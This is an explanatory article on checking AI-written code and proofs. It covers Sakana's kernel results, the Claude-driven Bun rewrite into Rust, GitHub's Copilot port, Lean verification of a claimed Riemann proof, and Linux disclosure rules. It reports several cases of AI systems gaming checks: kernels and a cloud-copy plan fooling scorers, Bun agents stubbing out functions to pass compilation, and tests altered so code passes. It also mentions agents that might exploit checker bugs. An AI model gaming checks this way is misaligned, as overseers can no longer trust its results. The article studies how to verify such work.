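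An auditor also needs inputs that the search never used. For ordinary PyTorch operations, anyone can generate random numbers and run both versions on them. When Lange and colleagues tried their revised kernels on new input sizes, two simple operations lost much of their speed advantage, while a more complex one kept it.

The remaining requirement is a second checker written by someone else, or at least written separately. Running the original evaluator again is not enough, as Oved and colleagues found on a task that asks for a cheap way to copy data between cloud regions. The scorer took the network's prices from data the program itself had submitted, so a plan could deliver everything and still appear to cost a fraction of its true price. A second run reproduced the same false price, and the team found the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. They limited the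 compute these audits took by re-running a program only when it would have taken the lead, which meant about six re-runs per search instead of 200.

Sakana's error was corrected within days, mainly because outsiders supplied the second checker by timing the published kernels themselves. Researchers have argued about AlphaChip for years without access to Google's test blocks, and nobody outside Google can test the Borg rule on the workload it was made for. Sakana's extraordinary claims also attracted people to check them. A smaller false gain could have survived much longer, even with all the code public. On the cloud-copying task, the exploit raised one system's advantage over the baseline only from 1.05 to 1.08, which would not look suspicious.

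Sakana's announcement page now has the title and abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* in place of the original ones. A copy of the first paper is still available with the original speedups. It includes the first correction but is still dated February 20, so a reader can't tell from the date which version it is.

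## The Bun runtime rewritten by AI in eleven days

Outsiders found Sakana's error by running its GPU kernels one at a time, but Jarred Sumner's change to Bun was far too large to check that way. On May 14, 2026, Sumner, who created Bun, merged about a million new lines of code that Claude had written and no person had read in full. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on it.

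In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun from Zig, a low-level language comparable to C, into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was reporting on his employer's model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The code and its history are public, however, and outsiders have examined both.

### Why Sumner left Zig

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and a long list of memory bugs. In Zig, the programmer has to write the instruction that gives memory back when the program has finished with it. Leaving out that instruction causes a leak, and the program slowly fills the computer's memory. Continuing to use memory after giving it back is worse, because that memory may by then hold something else, as it did when PyTorch gave Sakana's kernels memory that still held the right answers. JavaScript frees memory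 automatically, and bugs often arose where this automatic system met Zig's manual one.

Rust's compiler rejects most of these mistakes before the program runs. Each value has one owner, and the compiler adds the instruction to free the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow a reference to the value, but the compiler rejects any program in which the reference might outlive the value. Safe Rust can still leak memory, stop with an error or compute the wrong answer.

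Large rewrites have a bad reputation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a nine-month estimate can turn into two years because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one needs. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year. To limit the risk, he had Claude translate the program file by file and keep its structure, so that anyone who understood the Zig code could follow the Rust version.

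### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

Sumner first discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours. Claude turned the conversation into a guide, PORTING.md, that matched Zig patterns with Rust ones. Agents then proposed how long the memory behind the program's data fields had to last and recorded this in a second file, LIFETIMES.tsv. Sumner read both files and tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 Zig files.

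For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version. Two others, who did not see the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong, checked it for errors. A fourth agent applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the repository and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

The result did not compile, and the agents used the compiler's roughly 16,000 errors as a to-do list. Some got rid of errors by replacing whole functions with empty stubs, which, like Sakana's do-nothing kernels, passed the check without doing the work. Agents also added long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and agents stopped adding both the stubs and the comments within a few hours.

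He handled most problems this way, changing the instructions instead of repairing the code himself. He also read a lot of the Rust next to the original Zig and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. He couldn't have read everything. At 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, reading day and night for all 11 days would have covered about 13% of the million lines. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

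### Code that the compiler takes on trust

Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as unsafe, which allows it to use raw memory addresses and call C functions without the compiler checking that the memory is still valid. The whole program's memory safety then depends on every unsafe block being correct. By July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) gives a community count of 13,365 blocks. Most are a single line that calls a C library or uses an address that came from C++.

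One bug that the reviewing agents caught shows why these places are dangerous. Bun called libuv, a C library, to close a pipe (a channel between two programs). libuv doesn't finish closing a pipe immediately, and Bun has to keep the pipe's memory until it does. But the pipe's owner in the Rust code went out of use at once, so Rust would have freed the memory while libuv was still using it, and Bun would later have freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. The corrected version stops Rust from freeing the memory automatically.

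Porting Bun from Zig to Rust left much less code to search for memory bugs, because Zig allowed unsafe operations on any line and Rust confines them to about 3.5% of the code. Piirainen therefore goes too far in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* by taking the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the port failed to deliver the memory safety that was supposed to justify it. Reviewers still have to read beyond the unsafe blocks, though. A block that fetches item *i* from a list without checking the list's length is correct only if the safe code around it worked out *i* correctly.

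Even careful programmers can make memory errors in a small amount of unsafe code. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft team found memory bugs in Rust's standard libraries, including some that safe code could trigger. Bun's new code also had memory bugs. A later commit fixed a command that kept using a project's settings after Bun had freed the memory that held them.

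The port also left Bun's C and C++ libraries unchanged. Hacktron's *Node2Shell* describes a critical flaw in Google's decoder for Brotli, a compression format. Crafted data could use the flaw to crash a program or, in some setups, run an attacker's code. It affected Bun versions 1.0.21 to 1.4.4, which include releases from before and after the port.

### The old program as the specification

The main check that the two versions of Bun behave alike was Bun's test suite. Because the tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, they test Bun from outside and work whichever language Bun is written in. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. Nobody has a machine-checked proof that the two versions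 behave alike, and equivalence checking is not feasible for a program of this size.

He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. But Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics had found tests altered so that the Rust version would pass. Some such edits are legitimate. One test gave Bun a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 deep and expected an error, because reading so deep a file used to exhaust the stack, a limited area of memory. The Rust version needed less stack, so it read the file and failed the test. A person still has to judge whether an edit corrects an outdated expectation or hides a fault.

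Engineers can go beyond a fixed test suite with differential testing, which runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. They don't need to know the right answers, so a computer can generate millions of inputs. The old program in effect becomes the specification, as the reference design does when engineers check a rewritten circuit. Unlike a solver, differential testing covers only the inputs it runs.

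Running both versions on a few thousand randomly shortened files would almost certainly have exposed one of the port's bugs, which was in a function that turns stored bytes into text. UTF-16, a common text encoding, uses two or four bytes per character, so a complete text has an even number of bytes. Given an odd number, the Zig version ignored the last byte, while the Rust version crashed the whole process. After finding the difference, an engineer would have had to decide whether ignoring the byte was correct. Bun's developers changed the Rust version to ignore it too.

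Sumner doesn't describe a large comparison of this kind. His agents compared the source files, and the test suite checked the new program against the old one's expected results. After the merge, his team added fuzzing for all of Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files). The fuzzer ran them 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes. But fuzzing mostly finds crashes, so it could miss a parser that read 10 as 100 without crashing. A comparison with the old version would show the difference.

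Differential testing can't find bugs that both versions share, or differences that appear only in conditions the tests don't create. A failure in how Bun stores long file names involved both. The Zig version stored the names in blocks of 2,048. The agents used 64 as a placeholder, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, but the placeholder stayed. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which real projects reached. At that limit, the program also ran into an old bug that Claude had copied from the Zig code, where it tried to use a position just past the end of a list. Rust's checks stopped the program there, whereas the Zig version would have written over neighboring memory on Mac and Linux.

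A test would have needed more than 270,000 long file names to reveal any difference. A person reading that line would have seen the comment and known the work was unfinished.

Another bug would have been harder to catch by reading the code. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its parentheses, but Rust's `debug_assert!` and everything inside it are removed from release builds, the optimized versions that users install. One translated line both recorded a file that needed refreshing and checked the result. Release builds therefore never recorded the file, and Bun's development server stopped updating some pages correctly. The Zig and Rust lines look almost identical, and debug builds worked, so a comparison of the two versions would have had to use release builds to catch the bug. ChampSim had lost a safety check in the same way during the search for cache policies.

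Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke), all of which his team had fixed by July. He attributes most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

Tests that other people wrote are a more independent check. The release notes for Bun 1.4 (2026) report that it passes 403 of 415 tests from the HTTP section of the suite for Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace, but only 22 of 110 for Node's debugging interface. The team has since used the same method to port Microsoft's checker for TypeScript code from Go. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports that the port passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests.

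### Release and records

On May 5 Sumner suggested in an online discussion that the Rust code might never become part of Bun, according to Techzine. He merged it nine days later, and users could try it in Bun's canary version. Claude Code switched to it on June 17. Its median startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner wrote that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

The software developer Simon Willison checked this in his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet and the names of 563 Rust source files. The stable release followed on August 20, so Claude Code's users had been running the port for about nine weeks by then.

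The unusually full generation record includes the guide, the history of about 6,500 commits (saved changes), the test results of each build, and the name of the engineer who merged the code. Some commits include a note that a reviewing agent prompted them. Outsiders can therefore trace much of the code to the step that produced it, which nobody could do with AlphaDev's sorting routines when they entered LLVM. Repeating the work exactly would be harder, since the model was a pre-release version and Sumner gives at least one important prompt only approximately.

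The port's effect on Bun's performance is hard to isolate. In July, Sumner measured speed gains of 2% to 5%. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes because the new version no longer leaked memory after each run. The August release notes claim much larger gains, such as starting twice as fast on Linux, but they also describe changes to Bun's memory allocator that didn't depend on the new language.

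Bun v1.4.1 (2026) fixed 202 issues in September but broke programs that used Elysia, a popular web framework, until Bun v1.4.2 repaired them. The 202 issues include both old and new bugs, so the total can't be used to judge the port.

### The argument over unread code

*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) is the best-known criticism of the rewrite. Andrew Kelley created Zig, and his foundation used to receive $60,000 a year from Bun, so he had a stake in the matter. He asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

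The compiler now catches many of the memory bugs that the tests used to miss. Tests are poor at finding a missing instruction in a rarely used error path, but Rust's ownership rules apply there too. Kelley is still right about mistakes in logic, which the compiler accepts. The placeholder of 64 got past the compiler, the tests and two AI reviewers. On Sumner's figures, the rewrite still looks like a net improvement, with 19 known regressions against 128 old bugs fixed by July, though neither total includes unnoticed bugs.

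Kelley also objects to the comparison with Zig, arguing that the speed gains came from an optimization Zig already offered and that the team could have made the program smaller without changing languages. Sumner writes that his team had been fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the team told him in calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. If he is right, the old code never got the scrutiny that the new code has had since the merge.

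Piirainen is more worried about what happens after the port. In one month before the August release, an automated account called robobun made 15,800 commits to Bun and Sumner made 790. The project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. Sumner's team has run 11 rounds of security review since the merge, but with another Anthropic tool, which may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code.

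Others admire the method. Willison (2026) called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". In *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, a developer defends releasing a port in a language he can't write, arguing that the port inherits the old program's behavior, edge cases and tests. The approach works best when the old program is good and its tests are thorough.

Microsoft had advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", as part of a plan to replace its C and C++ code. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize systems of several million lines within months. Sumner beat the advertised pace, but he had created the program himself, and its tests didn't depend on the old language. A bank replacing a decades-old system may not have these advantages.

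### GitHub's gradual port

GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime in stages, an approach that Sumner had rejected because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how the company used its Copilot agent to port the agent's own runtime from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) questions headlines that credited one engineer and $120,000 of model use. Working in stages gives engineers a much smaller change to search when something breaks, but the average pull request still contained about 6,250 lines of the final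 code, which would take more than 12 hours to read carefully at 500 lines an hour. Reading all the code at that pace would have kept nearly three people busy full-time throughout the project.

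## Machine-checked proofs of code and mathematics that nobody has read in full

People cannot carefully read code at the rate AI produced it for Bun or GitHub, but in some cases a machine can check it instead. AlphaDev's evaluator tried every ordering of a few items, and solvers can compare two versions of a circuit. A proof assistant is more general, because it checks proofs about almost anything that people can state exactly, including software and pure mathematics. The proof's author can be careless or even dishonest, since anyone can rerun the check.

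Mathematicians turned to such programs because human review has limits too. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of work, a panel of twelve referees was only "99%" certain that the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then organized a computer check, which lasted from 2003 to 2014.

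### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013, is a programming language and a proof assistant. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and the proof is an expression, much like a piece of code. Every expression has a type. The type of a function might be "takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. To check a proof, a computer works out the proof's type step by step and compares it with the statement.

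A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs. The rest of Lean is large and offers shortcuts and automation, but it has to translate every proof into the kernel's minimal language. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this division lets people export a finished proof and check it without trusting the rest of Lean. If a language model makes a wrong step, the kernel rejects the proof.

Here is a deliberately useless sorting function, with a theorem about it:

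```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that takes a list of whole numbers and always returns an empty list. The theorem is that, for every input, each number in the output is at most as large as any number after it. The proof, after the last `:=`, is a rule from Lean's library that an empty list meets any condition of this kind. The kernel accepts the proof, and the theorem is true.

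Like LLVM's old sorting tests, this specification covers only the order of the output. One more condition in Lean, `(sort xs).Perm xs`, requires the output to be a permutation of the input. For the input 3, 1, 2, the author would then have to prove that an empty list is a rearrangement of those three numbers. No such proof exists, so a sound kernel would reject any attempt, whether by a person or a model.

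Insertion sort, which puts each item in its place among those already sorted, can be proved by induction to meet both requirements for lists of any length. Inserting one item into an ordered list keeps the list ordered and adds only that item. An empty list is already sorted, so both requirements still hold after every insertion. Testing every ordering, as AlphaDev's evaluator did, works only up to a fixed length.

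### Seventeen million lines in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals 0). These zeros govern how evenly the primes are spread. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take one person about 17 years of full-time work.

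Alpöge published no version of the proof for human readers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His own understanding therefore did not guarantee that the proof was correct.

The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

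The first criterion is that the statement is the right one, which people had to check by reading it. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude had no chance to tailor it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a journal 16 months before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement fits on one line. In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s that is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

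The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians have long known about. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the exclusion keeps that value from affecting the theorem. Experts also had to vet the underlying definitions, above all that of the zeta function. If it were defined as always equal to 1, it would have no zeros and the hypothesis could be proved in one line.

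The second criterion is that the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) of MIT also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files in his check were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so the proof's author had not slipped an altered definition into the library.

The third is that the code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared the statement in that file with the theorem Alpöge had proved and found that they matched.

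The fourth is that the proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several checkers written by other programmers. Nanoda, written in Rust, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. These checkers read the proof as plain data from an export of about 62 gigabytes. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious author could use one to try to tamper with Lean itself, but could not do so through the export, because it is never run.

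Sutherland also listed the result's axioms, the assumptions it takes without proof. It depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements that imply each other as equal, the second lets a proof choose an object once it has shown that one exists, and the third makes related objects equal when a proof groups them together. A gap in the proof would have appeared in the list as an extra axiom.

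Each of these steps blocks a different trick. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all compile, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Two of the tricks show up in the list of axioms. One skips the kernel, so a checker catches it by replaying the proof. Three rely on misleading definitions and pass every automated check, including a separate kernel in Rust, so a person has to read the definitions to catch them.

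In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on the university's servers and published his scripts. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it too.

Both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks, so Anthropic's model helped check a proof that Anthropic's model had found. The checks are still independent, because anyone can run the same ordinary commands without Claude. Sutherland published those commands, along with hashes of the files. Running the commands takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, which many universities and companies can provide.

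Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof works. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't prove any of them outright. The shorter Lean version should make the proof easier to understand.

### When a checker accepts something false

Like any program, a kernel can have bugs, and the serious ones are soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. Buzzard's post mentions one that Lean's developers reported on in August 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that such discoveries spiked briefly as AI models became good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner had seen this only when someone had asked the agent to try.

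The main defense against a bug in a proof checker is to use several checkers. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena now compares 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to assembly. A false proof would have to get past all of them, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

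However, they all apply the same logic and would share any flaw in it. Breitner's con-leche addresses this with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Because con-leche is written in Lean, a fault in Lean's compiler could still affect the running program, which is a good reason to keep using nanoda as well.

Compiler faults of this sort do happen. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how the security company obtained a bogus proof from a single faulty function, which extracts part of a text. By its definition in Lean's logic, the function should return nothing when asked for one byte far past the end of the text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` feature lets a proof rely on running compiled code, so the company could prove both that the result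 was empty and that it wasn't. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel had no bug in this case, and the list of axioms contained a fourth entry that showed the use of compiled code. The fault affected Lean 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But that proof depends only on the three standard axioms, so it did not rely on compiled code.

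A kernel also cannot check whether people have asked the right question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. Outsiders built their own checkers, and the proof passed. Mathematicians were still discussing whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with de Moura.

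OpenAI then released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard writes that authors have since withdrawn three, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. He also warns that nobody has yet run the four tests on many of the papers with Lean code.

### A compression library with a proof

Proofs about software depend on more than proofs in mathematics do, because people run the software. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into a Lean program called lean-zip. The program passed zlib's test suite, and the model then proved it correct, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*.

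One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original. The theorem is short enough to read in a minute, and the kernel checks the proof. But on its own it is a weak specification, because a compressor and a decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files from other programs. Tests against zlib and lean-zip's other proofs about the compression format fill some of this gap.

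kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker, a Claude agent, would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the Lean application code, which is strong evidence that the approach works. C libraries of this kind have had such errors for decades.

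It found two faults outside the proofs. The first was in the code that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had written theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the program tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file could crash the program by listing a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. If the size listed in a ZIP file is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, as the sum in the faulty midpoint function does. The runtime then reserves a tiny block, and the program can write far past the end of it, which an attacker may be able to use to take control. When the post appeared, the bug affected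 every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting review.

The two cases therefore have different trusted bases:

| | Riemann hypothesis proof | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|
| What people must read | The one-line statement and the definitions it uses | The theorems about compressing and decompressing |
| What must work | Lean's logic with three axioms, one sound checker, and the computer running it | The same, plus Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler and the operating system |
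| What nobody needs to trust | Claude, Alpöge and the 17 million lines | The AI model and its proofs |
| What the proof leaves out | An explanation people can follow | The archive reader, running time and memory use |

The kirancodes.me post recalls a 2011 study with a similar pattern, which found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, but none in its verified optimization steps. By June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) showed a revised lean-zip theorem in which the caller limits the size of the output. Such limits are a common defense against small files that fill memory when decompressed.

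### What verification costs now

Proofs of software used to be too expensive for most companies. The team behind seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. The proofs had more than 20 lines for every line of C. De Moura gives the same tenfold figure in the Superinteressante interview and says verification was therefore worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

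ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), an engineer's account of writing a decoder in Lean for the compression format Zstandard, suggests that proofs can take much less work. The decoder uses a table of states. Each state stands for a symbol, and the next few bits of the file determine which state comes next. In an example with 16 states, the symbol B has five, which lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. Each of the 16 states can therefore be reached from exactly one of B's states, and a fast decoder relies on this being true for every symbol.

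The Zstandard standard supplies three sample tables for testing. The engineer instead stated the property for every table the function could build, and several language models proved it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. The theorem applies only when the function produces a table, so a function that never produced one would satisfy it. Tests on the three samples would catch such a function, so they were still worth keeping.

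This is one engineer's experience with a small function, and the engineer warns that the effort may grow quickly in larger systems. The models also had to change the code to make it easier to prove. The finished decoder ran ten times slower than the standard one. To recover the speed, the engineer tried to prove hand-optimized machine instructions equivalent to Lean functions, but this worked only for tiny ones.

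Amazon's cloud division uses a less laborious combination of proof and testing for Cedar, its language for access rules. According to the Lean website, engineers write a model of the system in Lean, prove its security properties, and then check the fast production code against the model by differential testing. The production code itself is unproven, but people can trust the model it is tested against, which was not true of Bun's old Zig code.

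A full proof about Bun's new code would also be difficult because Rust's official specification is unfinished, as the security firm zkSecurity points out. For now, the compiler's output determines what a Rust program means. Before proving anything about the code, someone would have to write down precisely what Rust's instructions do, and that description would become part of the trusted base.

### Who writes the specification

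Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed, but most software has no such statement. A company may ask the same AI agent to write the program, the specification and the proof. The agent can then make its job easier by proving a weaker property, much as Sakana's search found kernels that did no work.

A person therefore has to write the specification, or at least approve it, and then keep the agent from changing it. This requires far less reading than checking the program would. Engineers can also test a specification by trying to satisfy it with a bad program, such as a sorting function that returns nothing or a compressor that leaves its input unchanged. If the bad program passes, the specification needs another condition.

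Even a complete specification of sorting leaves out speed. A program that tried every rearrangement of its input until it found an ordered one would satisfy it. For 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10^18 rearrangements, which could take 77 years to try at a billion a second. Engineers can prove theorems that limit the number of steps, but AlphaDev's results show that step counts can be poor predictors of running time on a real processor.

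The ImperialViolet post describes a subtler case. Lean can change an array in place only if nothing else in the program refers to it; otherwise it copies the whole array first. A small edit that keeps a second reference can therefore make a program drastically slower, even though every theorem about its results remains true.

Side effects, such as sending data over a network, are also difficult because a theorem about a function's return value doesn't cover them. Lean's types show which functions may read files or use the network, so a reader can at least see where to look. But Lean also lets a programmer replace a function with outside code when the program runs, as the ImperialViolet engineer did for the tiny machine-code functions. The kernel doesn't check that the replacement does the same thing, so a dishonest author could put anything there. A reviewer has to search for such replacements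 separately.

Fairness among users is harder still, because people disagree about what it means. Suppose one user submits 99 one-minute jobs to a machine and another submits a single job just afterwards. If the machine serves jobs in order of arrival, the second user waits 99 minutes. If it alternates between users, the second user waits one minute and the first user's last job finishes a minute later. An engineer could prove that a scheduler follows either rule, but somebody has to choose between them. People could easily agree on the weaker condition that every job eventually runs, but a scheduler that made the second user wait a year would meet it. A theorem about typical waiting times would also need an assumption about which jobs will arrive.

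## Labelling machine-written code in the Linux kernel

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel still rely heavily on reading code to check it. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, to the maintainers, each of whom decides what to accept into one part of the kernel. In 2025, a patch that wasn't labelled as machine-written showed that how a maintainer reads code depends partly on who he thinks wrote it.

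### The patch that nobody had labelled

At a conference in June 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin said that a language model had written all of a patch credited to him in Linux 6.15, including its description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reported on the talk for LWN, a news site about Linux, and some readers were baffled that Levin had not disclosed the model's role.

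The patch replaced a hand-written hash table in the kernel's tracing code with the kernel's standard one. The old code gave the table's size as 128 (2^7), while the standard functions expect only the exponent, so the model correctly wrote 7. It dropped a calculation that was no longer needed. But it also removed `__read_mostly`, a marker that makes the compiler store a rarely changed variable away from ones that change often, so that processors can read it faster.

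Steve Rostedt, who had merged the patch, wrote on LWN that he missed the deletion because he thought Levin had written the code and would not have removed the marker without mentioning it (posting as nevets, 2025, *ReviewGPT*). The deletion probably did no harm, because the table affects only trace output, where speed matters little. Levin replied that he had missed it too, although he wrote the standard hash table code himself (posting as sashal, 2025, *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*).

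Levin also asked why such patches should need a label now, when developers had been sending patches made with Coccinelle for over a decade. Coccinelle applies a rewriting rule across C code, so a reviewer can read the rule once and expect the same change everywhere, whereas a language model can make an unrelated change on any line. Another LWN reader argued that nobody discloses which text editor they used and that only the patch's correctness matters. Rostedt's experience is evidence against this, since he would have read the same lines more suspiciously if he had known where they came from.

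### How the maintainers reached a rule

*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes the proposals that followed. David Alan Gilbert wanted a `Generated-by` line in the description of any patch made with a tool, including Coccinelle. Levin preferred the existing `Co-developed-by` line, which normally names a human co-author. Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes objected that the kernel first needed a policy on whether to accept such patches.

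David Hildenbrand feared contributors who could not explain their own patches and would paste his questions into an AI tool. Kees Cook called a ban "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", and Mark Brown expected people to use the tools without saying so, whatever the rule. Several developers wanted patches to name the tool, so that maintainers could later find everything it had produced if it turned out to introduce a particular kind of bug or reproduce protected code. Jakub Kicinski thought the information mattered only during review and was otherwise free advertising.

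Kernel developers also disagreed about which uses of AI should be disclosed. Levin asked whether disclosure should cover code completion, in which an editor suggests the rest of a line. Rostedt suggested requiring disclosure whenever AI creates an algorithm for the developer, which would cover a new scheduling rule but not a corrected typo.

The kernel's senior maintainers met in Tokyo on December 10, 2025. According to LWN's *Leading items* (2025), they agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch and that patches made without human involvement were unwelcome. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted to encourage disclosure without hard rules about its form. Ted Ts'o pointed out that some contributors would lie. Levin answered that the models, at least, would follow a rule written into the kernel's documentation. He promised to propose one but not to enforce it.

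A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list that month introduced the `Assisted-by` line, which contains the tool's name and the exact model version. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, submitted the policy documents for Linux 7.0 in February 2026.

### Why the model's name disappeared

The requirement to name the model lasted about six months. On July 1, 2026, the developer Christian Brauner asked why the kernel needed it. Corbet recalled that it would let maintainers find the commits a model might have tainted if a court ruled against the model over copyright or if it proved prone to certain security flaws. He could not say whether this would ever be useful in either case.

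Jeff Layton then proposed dropping the `Assisted-by` requirement because many contributors ignored it. Corbet replied that one of the main reasons was that contributors didn't know about the rule. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer quoted on the Linux kernel mailing list, wanted to keep the line as a "signal" that a patch needed a different kind of review, but didn't care about the model's name. Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab, noted that some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret. Brauner would have let each part of the kernel set its own rule.

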